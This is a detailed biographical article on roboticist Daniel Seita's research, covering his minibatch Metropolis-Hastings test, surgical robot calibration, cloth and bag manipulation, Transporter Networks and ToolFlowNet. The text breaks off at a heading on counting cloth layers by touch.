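# Daniel Seita's career in robot learning, from Berkeley to USC

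## From Williams College to robotics at Berkeley, 2010 to 2018

Daniel Seita is a computer scientist who studies how robots can learn to handle difficult objects, such as cloth, bags and clutter. He has been an assistant professor at the University of Southern California (USC) since August 2023, according to his curriculum vitae (Seita, 2024). Before that, he earned a bachelor's degree at Williams College and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and held a postdoctoral position at Carnegie Mellon University. On his homepage, *Daniel Seita*, he describes his long-term aim as robots that can work in unstructured environments, meaning homes and other places not arranged for a machine.

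### Robot manipulation and how robots learn it

Robot manipulation is the use of a robot's arms, hands or tools to move and change objects. Factories have relied on it for decades, mostly with rigid parts in known places. A robot can work out where every point on a rigid part lies from a model of the part and six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. A deformable object, such as cloth, rope, a bag or a liquid, changes shape when a robot handles it, and no short list of numbers describes that shape. A T-shirt dropped on a table can land in practically endless ways, most of which hide part of the shirt from the camera. When the robot pulls one corner, the movement of the rest depends on friction, stiffness and any folds underneath.

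Engineers can program a robot's movements by hand, or they can train a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Plain copying is known to drift, because a small mistake puts the robot in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where the policy has nothing to copy, and the next mistake is larger. Seita describes a standard remedy, called DAgger, in a September 2019 entry on his blog, part of *My Blog Posts, in Reverse Chronological Order* (2019). The researcher trains a policy on the demonstrations, lets it run, and asks the demonstrator for the right action in each situation it reached. The researcher then adds those answers to the data and trains again, repeating the cycle until the policy stops changing.

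Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to obtain more of it. This takes a great deal of trial and error, and failures are hard to diagnose. In the same entry, Seita advises trying imitation learning, which he found far easier to use and debug, before deep reinforcement learning.

On robotics papers, the student who led the work is usually listed first and the supervising professor last. Seita uses asterisks to mark equal first authors and daggers to mark equal contributors further down the list. A 2019 paper on risk-averse reinforcement learning lists Xinlei Pan first, Seita second and the Berkeley professor John Canny last, so it is mainly Pan's project under Canny's supervision. Seita's own name comes last on several papers from his years at USC.

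### Williams College and the first years at Berkeley

Seita entered Williams, a liberal arts college in Massachusetts, in 2010, and for a long time expected to become a doctor or a lawyer. In *AccessComputing Student Profile*, Seita (2015) writes that he did not seriously consider a career in computer science until he attended the AccessComputing Summer Academy for Advancing Deaf and Hard of Hearing in Computing in 2011. He was the first deaf student at Williams, and he describes being among talented deaf students at the academy, where he rarely had to worry about communication, as a welcome change. He also says Williams provided excellent interpreters and note-takers. In the summers that followed, he joined two Research Experiences for Undergraduates, in which the US National Science Foundation pays for students to work on research projects, and he thinks these helped him get into Berkeley.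 He graduated in 2014 with a double major in computer science and mathematics.

He started the PhD that autumn with Canny, working on machine learning and human-computer interaction. In his first year he expected to stay at least six years, then look for a job as a professor or research scientist; the PhD took seven. Money was less of a constraint for him than for many doctoral students. Seita lists a two-year Berkeley Fellowship worth $59,000 and then a six-year fellowship worth $120,000 from Graduate Fellowships for STEM Diversity, which covered 2015 to 2021. In the summer of 2016 he interned at the National Security Agency, where he worked on reinforcement learning agents for defending computer networks.

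### Sampling with small batches of data

Seita's main work from these early years was a statistics paper unrelated to robots. *An Efficient Minibatch Acceptance Test for Metropolis-Hastings* (Seita, Pan and colleagues, 2016) addresses how to run a classic sampling algorithm on a dataset too large to read at every step.

A Bayesian statistician with N data points and a model with unknown parameters θ wants to know the posterior, the distribution that gives the plausibility of every value of θ in light of the data, and not just the single best value. The posterior is usually too hard to compute directly, so statisticians draw samples from it. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm does this with a random walk. At each step it proposes a new value θ′, compares it with the current value θ, and either moves to θ′ or stays at θ. When proposals are equally likely in both directions, the standard rule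 accepts every move to a more plausible value, and accepts a move to a less plausible one with probability equal to the ratio of the new value's plausibility to the current one's. If the walk runs long enough, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

The comparison is slow because the ratio contains one factor for each data point, the probability of that point under θ′ divided by its probability under θ. With a million data points, a single decision requires computing a million factors, and the sampler may still stay at θ. Neural network training avoids this problem by computing each update from a minibatch, a small random subset of the data, and Seita and his coauthors wanted to do the same for sampling.

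Taking the logarithm of the full ratio, written Δ, turns the product into a sum. The estimate Δ* from a minibatch of b points is the sum of their log-ratios, multiplied by N/b, plus the terms for the prior and the proposal, which do not involve the data. It is right on average, but each estimate has random error. Two methods from 2014, AustereMH by Anoop Korattikara and colleagues and MHSubLhd by Rémi Bardenet and colleagues, add data until the true value can be placed on one side of the acceptance threshold with confidence. Seita and colleagues prove that, in a simple Gaussian model, there is a fixed probability, whatever the size of N, that the true value is so close to the threshold that both methods read the entire dataset. The speed-up therefore cannot exceed a constant factor.

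Their alternative is to put the error to use. They replace the standard rule with a smoother one, published by A. A. Barker in 1965, which accepts a proposal with probability

g(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

This is the logistic curve. A log-ratio of 0, where θ and θ′ are equally good, gives an acceptance probability of 0.5. A log-ratio of 1 gives about 0.73, and a log-ratio of −1 about 0.27. The ratio of the last two probabilities is e to 1, the same as the ratio of the plausibilities, and this balance between forward and backward moves keeps the walk sampling from the posterior. Barker's rule rejects some proposals that the standard rule would accept, including half of ties on average.

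In return, the rule can work with a noisy estimate of Δ. Accepting with probability g(Δ) is equivalent to drawing a random number X from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, and accepting if Δ + X is greater than 0. The exact rule therefore already adds noise to Δ. By the central limit theorem, the minibatch estimate Δ* is roughly Δ plus a normally distributed error, so it already contains part of that noise. A correction variable supplies the rest, with its distribution chosen so that the normal error plus the correction follows the logistic distribution.

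For example, if a minibatch gives Δ* = 0.4 with an estimated variance of 0.6, the algorithm draws a normal random number with variance 0.4, which brings the total normal noise to a variance of 1. It then draws the correction from a distribution computed in advance, adds the three numbers and accepts the proposal if the sum is positive. The logistic distribution has a variance of about 3.29, so the correction supplies the remaining 2.29. Over many minibatches, the sampler will accept a proposal whose true log-ratio is 1 about 73 percent of the time, without computing that log-ratio. If the estimated variance is 1 or more, or if a bound on the departure from normality exceeds a preset tolerance, the algorithm enlarges the batch and checks again. The correction has no simple formula, so the researchers approximate it numerically on a grid.

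They compared the test with the two earlier methods on a mixture of Gaussians with a million data points and on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The table gives the average number of data points each method used per decision. AustereMH comes in two versions, a conservative one and one that needs an average over the whole dataset.

| Method | Gaussian mixture, 1,000,000 points | Digits, 13,000 points | Digits, 100,000 points |
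|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch test with correction | 182 | 125 | 217 |
| AustereMH, whole-dataset average | – | 974 | 1,098 |
| AustereMH, conservative | 13,541 | 1,924 | 2,796 |
| MHSubLhd | 65,759 | 10,783 | 14,977 |

If anything, the comparison favors the older methods. The code for MHSubLhd and for the less conservative AustereMH scanned the full dataset at every step to obtain quantities those methods needed, but the counts exclude these scans.

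The variance of Δ* must stay below 1, which is a demanding condition. In the Gaussian example, the variance is (θ′ − θ)²N²/b. An efficient random walk takes steps of about 1/√N, which makes the variance about N/b, and that is below 1 only when the batch is larger than the dataset. Seita and his coauthors acknowledge that a small batch does not hold enough information to locate a sharp posterior. One remedy is to take smaller steps, but this makes the samples resemble each other more. Another is to raise the "temperature," which divides every log-likelihood by a constant and so flattens the posterior. Their experiments raise the temperature, using 10,000 for the Gaussian mixture, so the million points together carry about as much weight as 100 would at normal temperature. The savings in the table are real, but they were measured on flattened posteriors and do not mean that 182 points can stand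 in for a million at normal temperature.

The paper appeared at the 2017 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where it received an honorable mention for best student paper.

### A surgical robot that missed by millimeters

Seita moved into robotics gradually. Seita lists a 2016 paper, from before the UAI conference, on using patches of an object's surface to predict how robust a robot's grasp will be. The last author was Ken Goldberg, who runs AUTOLAB, Berkeley's robotics and automation laboratory, and who later became Seita's second advisor. A year later, Seita first led a robotics project with physical experiments. In *Fast and Reliable Autonomous Surgical Debridement with Cable-Driven Robots*, Seita, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) tried to automate the removal of dead or damaged tissue fragments, a tedious part of surgery.

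They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a platform built from parts of a commercial surgical robot. Cables drive its arms, which makes the arms compliant and so less likely to damage tissue. But the cables stretch, so the tool ends up a few millimeters from where the computer sent it. The same command tends to produce an error of the same size and direction, so a program can learn to correct for it.

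Seita and colleagues did this in two phases. In the coarse phase, they wrapped the tool in red tape and moved the arm along 57 random trajectories while a stereo camera tracked the tape and the robot recorded its own estimate of the tool's position. This gave 5,256 data points, and they kept the 1,939 that passed a check that both camera lenses had seen the same spot. They used these to train a neural network to convert a position seen by the camera, together with the tool's orientation, into the robot's own coordinates. In the fine phase, the robot used the network to aim at 35 printed circles, and a person pushed the tool by hand onto the center of each circle it had missed. They used the size and direction of each push to train random forests, which average many decision trees, with one forest for each of five gripper rotations. To aim at a new target, the robot adds the forest's correction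 to the network's output.

The simplest alternative, a single rotation and shift between camera and robot coordinates, left an average error of 4.55 mm. The network cut this to 2.14 mm and the forests to 1.08 mm.

The test used raisins and pumpkin seeds in place of tissue. In each trial, eight of them lay at least 3 mm apart on paper over a silicone sheet, and the robot had to carry each one to a receptacle. The gripper opened to 10 mm and the seeds were about 7 mm wide, which left little room for error. With both calibration phases, the robot removed 110 of 120 seeds and 119 of 120 raisins, or 95.4 percent overall, though the abstract gives 94.5. With the network alone, it removed 73 seeds and 113 raisins. The person who judged the outcomes did not know which calibration was running. Bad aim caused 34 of the failures on seeds with the network alone, but only one with the forests added. The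 other nine seeds missed with both phases slipped out of a gripper that had gone to the right place. Each fragment took about 7.3 seconds, compared with 15.8 in earlier work that used two arms.

That is a strong result for calibration but a modest one for surgery, since dry fragments lying apart on paper are very different from a wound. People scripted the robot's motions and learning only corrected its aim, so the robot did not learn a policy in the sense explained above. Seita and his coauthors defend this choice by arguing that a correction of a few millimeters should take fewer examples to learn than an entire behavior.

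### Writing for the public

Throughout this period Seita kept a personal blog, where he wrote about papers, conferences, exams and textbooks. From 2017 he was also the main maintainer of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) Blog, in which students, postdocs and faculty explain their research to a general audience, according to AIhub's *BAIR blog*. He mostly asked people for posts and prepared them for publication. He contributed three himself while a student, beginning in August 2017 with one on the Metropolis-Hastings paper, written with Canny. By April 2020 the blog had 5,878 email subscribers. In *My Third Berkeley AI Research Blog Post* (2020), Seita reported that about 41 percent of them opened a typical announcement and 6.8 percent of those clicked through, which works out to about 160 readers per mailing. Most of the traffic must have come from elsewhere, because his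 first two posts had drawn about 10,000 views each. He estimated that 85 percent of the audience was male, and he solicited posts from women slightly more often than from men to balance the authorship. He admitted in the same entry that he probably spent too much time blogging for a PhD student, but enjoyed it too much to stop.

Every year he also published short reviews of the books he had read. The 2018 list covered 34 books, all nonfiction, several of them about AI and its effects on business. In his review of a book on driverless cars, he found the case for full automation compelling because a human driver cannot immediately refocus when the car needs help. His clearest remark on the dangers of AI is in the same list, published at the end of December. Reviewing *LikeWar*, a book on the use of social media as a weapon, he named AI's ability to generate fake images as a source of further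 trouble and wrote that such things kept him up at night. This worry is about how people will use AI, and it doesn't show whether he thought AI systems might escape human control.

### The qualifying exam

Berkeley requires doctoral students to defend a research plan before four professors, and Seita did so on April 24, 2018. His committee members were Canny, Goldberg, robot learning specialist Sergey Levine, and Masayoshi Tomizuka of the mechanical engineering department. The BAIR Blog had been Levine's idea, and he agreed at once to serve, telling Seita it was the least he could do. The rules required one member from outside the department, and Seita chose Tomizuka partly to show that his thesis was heading into robotics. To prepare, he did twelve full run-throughs and listed about 50 questions the professors might ask. Because of the technical vocabulary, he had requested sign language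 interpreters who already knew his work, but the university could find only one.

About a third of the talk covered the surgical robot, but the proposal was about robots that teach other robots. Goldberg interrupted with the obvious objection that the program could be copied from one robot to the other. Seita replied that copying is not teaching. Human teachers cannot transplant their brains into students or write out everything their brains do as explicit instructions, so they have to convey knowledge indirectly, and he wanted to know what happens when a machine must do the same. His answer explains what interested him, but not when an engineer would prefer teaching to copying. Tomizuka asked why the calibration method could work with cheaper sensors than earlier work had used.

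After the talk, Levine noted that Seita had described two kinds of interactive learning, one with a helpful teacher and one with an adversary, and asked whether he meant to pursue both. Seita said he did, but would start with the helpful teacher because adversarial training is tricky to get working. Goldberg then raised a harder problem, that a lesson that improves one skill may damage another. Seita proposed keeping a store of earlier, easier goals, retraining the student on them, and continuing to test it on skills it had already learned. He conceded that the details would depend on the problem.

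The committee passed him. Levine advised him to read more on active learning, which studies how a learner should choose its own examples. Goldberg showed him a video of a surgical robot folding origami and told him that this was his dissertation. Goldberg was not yet formally his advisor but became one afterward.

Seita carried out only part of the plan. He lists two workshop papers with Canny, from 2019 and 2021, on how a teacher should choose material for a reinforcement learning agent, but most of his effort went into other work. He spent much of 2018 on a robot that could make a bed, then moved on to fabric in general.

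## Teaching robots to handle cloth and bags at Berkeley, 2018 to 2021

The bed-making robot, a joint project between AUTOLAB and the Honda Research Institute, was Seita's first work on what became the subject of most of his dissertation. By the end of 2020, three more systems for handling cloth, cables and bags had followed, each intended to overcome a limitation of an earlier one.

### Making a bed

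*Deep Transfer Learning of Pick Points on Fabric for Robot Bed-Making* (Seita, Jamali and colleagues, 2018) reduced bed-making to one decision, where to grasp the blanket. The bed was a quarter-scale model, 91 cm long and 67 cm wide, with one end of the blanket fixed to the frame as if tucked in. A one-armed robot stood at a long side and took an image with a depth camera, which records distance instead of color. It grasped the blanket at the point a neural network chose and pulled toward the nearest uncovered corner. After at most four attempts, it moved to the other side.

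To get training examples, the researchers put a red mark on the corner of a white blanket, tossed the blanket onto the bed many times, and used software to find the mark in the color image. The network received only the matching depth image, where the mark does not show, so it had to find the corner from the blanket's shape. About half of the 2,018 images came from a Toyota HSR robot and the rest from a Fetch robot. The network was mostly YOLO, an object detector already trained on ordinary photographs, with a few new layers on top. Retraining all of YOLO doubled the error.

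Across both robots, the network covered an average of 92 percent of the bed's top surface with the blanket, compared with 83 percent for a rule that grasps the blanket's highest point and 95 percent for people who clicked on grasp points in the same depth images. Each method had 24 trials on the HSR and 15 to 19 on the Fetch. The highest-point rule often did well on its first pull, but that pull tended to fold the corner under, and later pulls could not free it. On two blankets of other colors, the network reached 92 and 93 percent coverage, compared with 86 percent on each for a version trained on color images.

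In his 2023 research statement, *Representations for Robot Manipulation*, Seita named two limits of this setup. The data had to come from physical robots, and the network chose only where to grasp, because the researchers had fixed the placing point in advance.

### Smoothing cloth with a simulated teacher

Seita, Ganapathi and colleagues addressed both limits in *Deep Imitation Learning of Sequential Fabric Smoothing From an Algorithmic Supervisor* (2019). They moved training into a simulator that models cloth as a 25 by 25 grid of points joined by springs, and had the network choose the whole movement. Each action is four numbers, two for the grasp point and two for the length and direction of the pull. The task is to spread a crumpled square of cloth over a flat area of the same size.

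The simulator tracks the exact position of all 625 points, so a simple algorithm can act as the teacher. It finds the corner farthest from its proper place and pulls it there. This gives about 95 percent coverage in simulation, but it would not work on a real robot, which has only camera images. The policy therefore learned to choose the teacher's actions from images alone. It first copied 2,000 simulated demonstrations at each of three difficulty levels, then trained with DAgger, which requires the teacher to keep supplying the right action. An algorithm can do this as often as needed. DAgger improved coverage by an average of 6.1 percent over plain copying.

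The researchers prepared the policies for a real camera through domain randomization, varying the cloth's color, the brightness, the shading and the camera position in the simulated images so that a real image would look like one more variation. They then tested the policies on the da Vinci surgical robot with a 5-inch square of cleaning cloth, without training on any real images. They ran 180 trials, 20 for each combination of difficulty level and image type. Policies that used both color and depth raised average coverage from 73 to 95 percent on the easiest starts, from 55 to 91 on the medium ones and from 42 to 83 on the hardest. Policies with color alone ended at 96, 88 and 75 percent, and those with depth alone at 79, 65 and 63.

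Depth had worked better for beds, so its weakness here is surprising. The researchers suspected the uneven texture of the real cloth, which the simulated depth images did not reproduce. The depth policies also sometimes grasped a nearly smooth cloth near its center and undid the smoothing. When several corners are equally far from their places, any of them is a correct choice, but a network trained to output a single point with the smallest squared error tends toward their average, which for all four corners is the middle of the cloth.

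In the same year, Seita received the Eugene L. Lawler Prize, which carried $2,000.

### Predicting what the cloth will look like

The smoothing policy could do no other task. Learning to fold would have required another teacher algorithm, which is harder to write for folding than for smoothing. *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Multi-Step, Multi-Task Fabric Manipulation* (Hoque, Seita and colleagues, 2020) used no teacher. Seita shared first authorship with Ryan Hoque, a Berkeley student he mentored.

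Seita and his colleagues had a simulated robot make 105,045 random pulls on a cloth and trained a network to predict the next images, in color and depth, from the current image and a planned series of pulls. A person gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The planner draws 2,000 random sequences of up to five pulls, predicts the outcome of each, and ranks them by how closely the final predicted image matches the goal, pixel by pixel. It draws new sequences that resemble the best 400 and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out only the first pull of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again, so prediction errors have less chance to accumulate.

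The table gives average final coverage in simulated smoothing over 200 trials per entry, with the average number of actions in parentheses.

| Method | Easy start (78% covered) | Medium start (58%) | Hard start (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling at the largest wrinkle | 91.3% (5.4) | 87.0% (7.6) | 73.6% (8.9) |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 87.1% (8.7) | 82.0% (9.5) | 67.9% (12.9) |
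| Imitation learning from the corner-pulling teacher | 94.3% (3.3) | 92.8% (5.7) | 88.6% (10.1) |
| VisuoSpatial Foresight | 92.5% (8.3) | 90.3% (12.1) | 89.3% (13.1) |

VisuoSpatial Foresight thus roughly matched the method specialized for smoothing without any demonstrations, though it needed more actions. The same was true on the da Vinci robot, where it reached 93, 87 and 76 percent in five trials per level, while imitation learning reached 92, 84 and 75 percent in ten trials per level.

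Its main advantage was that it could take on a new task when given a new goal image. In simulation, it folded the cloth into a triangle in 18 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 10 with color images alone and in none with depth alone. It reached a harder goal, with two corners folded over each other, in 8 of 20 trials. On the physical robot, none of four attempts produced a clean fold. When the researchers replayed the robot's actions in the simulator, the cloth folded reasonably well. They concluded that the simulated physics was inaccurate and that the robot's imprecise grasps made the problem worse.

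In *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Physical Sequential Fabric Manipulation*, Hoque, Seita and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by using fewer pulls. The first system had needed about eight per fold, and every pull widened the gap between simulation and reality. They trained the predictor on new data with longer pulls, 30 percent of which started at a corner, and the fold then took two pulls in simulation. The physical robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. But it followed a plan fixed in advance, which was possible because the cloth always started flat, and it used the camera only to shift a grasp that would have missed the cloth. The double fold remained unreliable, succeeding 40 percent of the time in simulation with the best of the 12 combinations they tried.

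In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold single towels in 50 trials without a failure. The robot held each towel in the air so that gravity exposed its corners. The Berkeley work of 2020 and 2021 used one arm and left the cloth on the table, which suits large fabrics better, and it used the same predictor for several tasks. Since then, robots trained on far more demonstrations have folded shirts and other full-size garments.

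### Goal-Conditioned Transporter Networks

Planning with predicted images added about 20 seconds per action because the planner ran a large network thousands of times. Seita's next system went back to imitation learning, which needs a single pass through the network, but kept the goal image. He developed it as a research intern at Google from May to September 2020, working remotely under Andy Zeng, who had led the original Transporter Network work. *Learning to Rearrange Deformable Cables, Fabrics, and Bags with Goal-Conditioned Transporter Networks* (Seita, Florence and colleagues, 2020) describes the system.

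A Transporter Network chooses a pick-and-place action from an image of the table as seen from directly above. The image has 320 by 160 pixels, each covering a square about 3 mm wide. One network scores every pixel as a place to grasp, and the robot takes the best. To decide where to release, a second network, the "key" network, computes a list of numbers for every pixel, its features, which summarize the surroundings of that pixel. A third, the "query" network, does the same, and the program cuts a window of 64 by 64 pixels around the pick point out of its output. It then slides this window across the key features of the whole scene. At each position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products:

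score(p) = Σ query(pick + d) · key(p + d), summed over all pixels d in the window.

Here p is a possible placing point, and the robot releases at the p with the highest score. This compares all 51,200 pixels at once. The two regions don't have to look alike, because training adjusts the features until the score peaks where the demonstrator placed the object. A window around a cube can therefore match the opening of a bag. Because every pixel has its own score, two corners can both score highly without pushing the network toward the useless point between them.

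The design needs fewer demonstrations because its networks have a property called translation equivariance. They consist of convolutions, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. If a bag moves 10 cm to the right, its image moves 32 pixels, and the scores move 32 pixels with it. One demonstration of grasping a bag's rim therefore also trains the network to grasp it elsewhere on the table. A network that outputs coordinates directly would have to learn this from separate examples. The camera view must be from above, because from an angle the bag's apparent size and shape would change as it moved. The researchers also shifted and rotated the training images at random, which trained the network on other orientations.

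Seita and his coauthors added the goal image in two ways. The simpler version, Transporter-Goal-Stack, stacks the current and goal images into one input with twice as many channels. The other, Transporter-Goal-Split, runs the goal image through a fourth network and multiplies the resulting features, pixel by pixel, with the query and key features before the matching. This keeps the goal's layout, so what the goal shows at one spot on the table affects the scores at that spot. Both versions use the last image of each demonstration as its goal, so nobody has to supply goals separately for training.

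To test them, the researchers built DeformableRavens, a set of 12 tasks with a simulated robot arm. Five involve cables, three fabric and four bags. A script with access to the exact state of every object provides the demonstrations. The networks used for comparison received object positions from the simulator instead of images. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the tasks of shaping cables and moving fabric, where the scores give credit for the share of the cable in place or the area covered. For the four tasks with a goal image, the scores are those of Transporter-Goal-Split.

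| Task | Transporter, 10 demonstrations | Transporter, 1,000 | Best rival, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a looped cable onto a marked ring | 50.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Open a looped cable, no mark | 68.3 | 70.0 | 5.0 |
| Lay a cable along a marked shape | 80.6 | 86.5 | 0.5 |
| Lay a cable in a shape from a goal image | 75.1 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| Lay a cable in a line from a goal image | 95.6 | 99.2 | 77.4 |
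| Put a cube on a fabric and cover it | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.7 |
| Move a flat fabric onto a marked square | 86.5 | 88.8 | 71.3 |
| Move a flat fabric to match a goal image | 35.6 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Open a bag | 50.0 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| Open a bag, insert a cube, carry it to a mark | 36.7 | 51.7 | 31.7 |
| The same with two objects | 30.0 | 46.7 | 11.7 |
| Put an object in the bag shown in a goal image | 63.1 | 49.8 | 15.0 |

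The advantage is clearest on tasks without a goal image, where the Transporter usually performed better with ten demonstrations than competing methods did with 1,000. On the two tasks of carrying a filled bag, the policy succeeded more often than the script it had learned from, which succeeded in only 41.7 and 32.5 percent of its attempts. The researchers had trained the policy only on the script's successful attempts.

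Results with goal images were less steady. With 100 demonstrations, Transporter-Goal-Split did worse than the best rival on three of the four tasks. On the straight cable, its score fell from 95.6 with ten demonstrations to 53.9 with 100, then rose to 99.2 with 1,000. More data should not lower the score, and the researchers suspected that the networks needed longer training to tell the current image from the goal. All the scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of ten saved versions of each network, chosen by its results on the test trials themselves.

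Two failures were common in the bag tasks. A single bad action could cover the opening, and the robot rarely recovered. In other trials the object was in the bag but not properly enclosed, and it fell out when the robot lifted the bag. The simulation also simplified the problem. The gripper never lost its hold on the cloth, the researchers had programmed the lifting heights for each stage by hand, and in the tasks that involved moving fabric, the fabric started flat and unfolded.

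### Lifting real bags

The pandemic had ruled out physical experiments during the internship. In 2021, Seita, Kerr and colleagues tried a small part of the task on a two-armed robot, an ABB YuMi, and described the work in *Initial Results on Grasping and Lifting Physical Deformable Bags*. They laid a compostable trash bag on a surface with most of its opening facing up, and dropped a charging cable and a piece of cloth on top. The robot grasped the bag at two points, lifted it 40 cm and shook it. A trial counted as a success if both objects stayed off the surface.

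The robot succeeded in 14 of 15 trials when a person chose the grasp points, 10 of 15 when it grasped the leftmost and rightmost points of the bag, and 5 of 15 when it grasped random points. With so few trials, the difference between 10 and 5 could be chance, but the difference between 14 and 5 is too large for that. A person tended to choose the edges of the opening, which left a deep pouch, while the leftmost and rightmost points were often elsewhere on the bag.

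None of these methods used a trained policy, so the trial does not show how a Transporter Network would do on real bags. It did show that the simulator's assumption of a perfect grip was wrong. The bag sometimes slipped when a gripper caught only a thin layer, even though the researchers had doubled the bag to prevent this. A later project, AutoBag, addressed opening a bag and putting objects in it.

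### Teaching with data, and the dissertation

Seita's two workshop papers with Canny take up the teaching question from his qualifying exam and form a separate part of his dissertation, *Accelerating Robot Learning and Deformable Manipulation* (2021). The 2019 paper is named after the "zone of proximal development," educational psychology's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. It covers how to match a reinforcement learning agent to a suitable teacher and how to blend the teacher's examples into the agent's training. In *DCUR* (2021), Seita, Canny and two Berkeley students, Abhinav Gopal and Zhao Mandi, studied the order in which a student agent should receive a teacher's recorded data, with and without a small amount of the student's own experience. The experiments in this line of work used Atari games and simulated bodies, not cloth.

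Seita gave his dissertation talk over Zoom on May 13, 2021. In earlier talks he had grouped his research by technique: policies learned without a predictive model, planning with one, and Transporter Networks. He writes in *My PhD Dissertation Talk* (2021) that he wanted this talk to focus on robot learning, with deformable objects as one example. He therefore named the parts "Simulated Interactions," "Architectural Priors" and "Curricula," which also let him include the work with Canny. The smoothing and prediction papers fit the first heading because both used data from a simulator. The second covered the Transporter Network, whose structure builds in the assumption that an object can be handled the same way wherever it lies.

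He wrote that earlier in the PhD he had thought he would never reach this point. In the dissertation's acknowledgments, he describes a low in November 2015, when he felt he had let everyone down. Florian Pokorny and Jeff Mahler of Goldberg's laboratory brought him onto a project at that time, and he credits them with getting him into robotics. He compiled the dissertation over the summer from his main first-author papers. Canny and Goldberg co-chaired the committee, and Tomizuka was its third member.

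## Postdoctoral work at Carnegie Mellon and the move to a faculty post, 2021 to 2023

Seita joined David Held's group at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in September 2021 and stayed until July 2023. Held directs the Robots Perceiving And Doing lab, which studies how robots can handle unfamiliar, transparent or deformable objects. Most of Seita's robots at Berkeley had viewed a table from above, grasped at one point and released at another. That method is not enough for a ladle, which has to tilt and turn, or for a stack of cloth, where a camera cannot see how many layers the gripper is holding. At Carnegie Mellon, Seita worked on the ladle problem using three-dimensional data and on the cloth problem using touch.

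### ToolFlowNet

A program can turn a depth image into a point cloud by converting each pixel into a point with three coordinates. The cloud covers only the surfaces the camera can see, but it keeps the sizes and distances that a flat image distorts. Researchers had mostly used point clouds to recognize and outline objects. Seita, Wang and colleagues (2022) used them in *ToolFlowNet* to decide how a robot should move a tool.

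ToolFlowNet outputs an arrow for every point on the tool, showing where that point should go next. Seita and his coauthors call these arrows tool flow. The obvious alternative is to output the action directly, as three numbers for a shift and three for a rotation. ToolFlowNet's input is a segmented point cloud, in which each point is labeled with the object it belongs to. Its network is a version of PointNet++, an existing design that can produce an output for every point, and the program ignores outputs for points not on the tool.

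A rigid tool cannot follow hundreds of separate arrows, so the program looks for the one rotation R and translation t that come closest to satisfying them all. It takes the tool points before and after the predicted movement and subtracts each set's average position, which removes the shift and leaves the turn. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the rotation with the smallest squared error. The translation follows from

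t = c′ − Rc,

where c and c′ are the average positions before and after.

For example, suppose a flat tool has two points, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the network predicts the arrows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The points land at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and their average moves from c = (0.5, 0) to c′ = (0, 0.5). Measured from those averages, the second point goes from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), so the tool has turned 90 degrees counterclockwise. The same turn carries c to c′, so t is zero and the tool has turned about its first point. If the second arrow were (−1, 1.2), the tool would have to stretch to follow both arrows. The best fit would be the same turn plus an upward shift of 0.1, which leaves each point 0.1 from the end of its arrow.

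The policy learns by imitation. For each recorded action, training reduces the average distance between where the predicted action and the demonstrator's action would put the tool points. This avoids having to decide how many degrees of rotation error are as bad as a centimeter of translation error. A second, smaller penalty discourages arrows that differ from the rigid movement fitted to them, because noise in the arrows can otherwise cancel out and still produce a good action.

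Seita and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, scooping a floating ball out of water with a ladle and pouring water from one box into another. Each task had a version with three or four numbers per action and a version with all six numbers. The policies learned by copying a script's successful demonstrations, 25 for six-number scooping and 100 for the other versions. Six-number scooping was easier to learn because its ladle had a hole that let the water drain. The table gives each policy's success rate divided by the script's, so 1 means the policy did as well as the script.

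| Method | Scooping, 4 numbers | Scooping, 6 | Pouring, 3 | Pouring, 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFlowNet | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| ToolFlowNet without object labels | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Point cloud, action output directly | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Color and depth images with object labels | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Color and depth images without labels | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
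| Exact positions from the simulator | 1.15 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

ToolFlowNet has the best average, but the image network with labels matched it on two of the four task versions. These scores come from the best of 20 saved checkpoints of each network, chosen by results on the test trials. Averaged over all 20 checkpoints, ToolFlowNet still led that image network, 0.71 to 0.56. Some design choices also remain unsettled, since a variant trained directly on errors in rotation and translation scored 0.91 on six-number pouring, well above the full method, but did much worse elsewhere.

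The advantage seems to come from rotations, which were easier to learn through a set of arrows than directly, although the arrows contain the same information. When the researchers repeated the scooping task with demonstrations that never turned the ladle, ToolFlowNet scored 0.77 and the network that outputs the action directly scored 0.82, a difference within the variation between runs. They also tried four other ways of writing a rotation as numbers in the direct network, and all four did worse than the original.

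The need for labels is a limitation, because the simulator supplies them but a physical robot has to work out which object each point belongs to. Without labels, ToolFlowNet's average fell to 0.72, still above the 0.61 of the image network without labels.

For the physical test, a person guided the arm of a Sawyer robot through 125 demonstrations of scooping a ping-pong ball out of a box of water, and the researchers trained on 100 of them. They dyed the water red so that software could pick out the yellow ball by color, and they used a scanned model of the ladle because the arm hid part of it from the camera. The robot lifted out the ball in 41 of 50 trials (82 percent). In the other nine, the ladle got stuck against the wall of the box. The demonstrations contained only translations, and the controller kept the ladle from rotating. This was the one setting where tool flow had shown no advantage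 in simulation, and the researchers reported no physical tests of a competing method. The results therefore show that the system works with real sensor data, but they don't show that tool flow was the reason it succeeded.

### Counting cloth layers by touch

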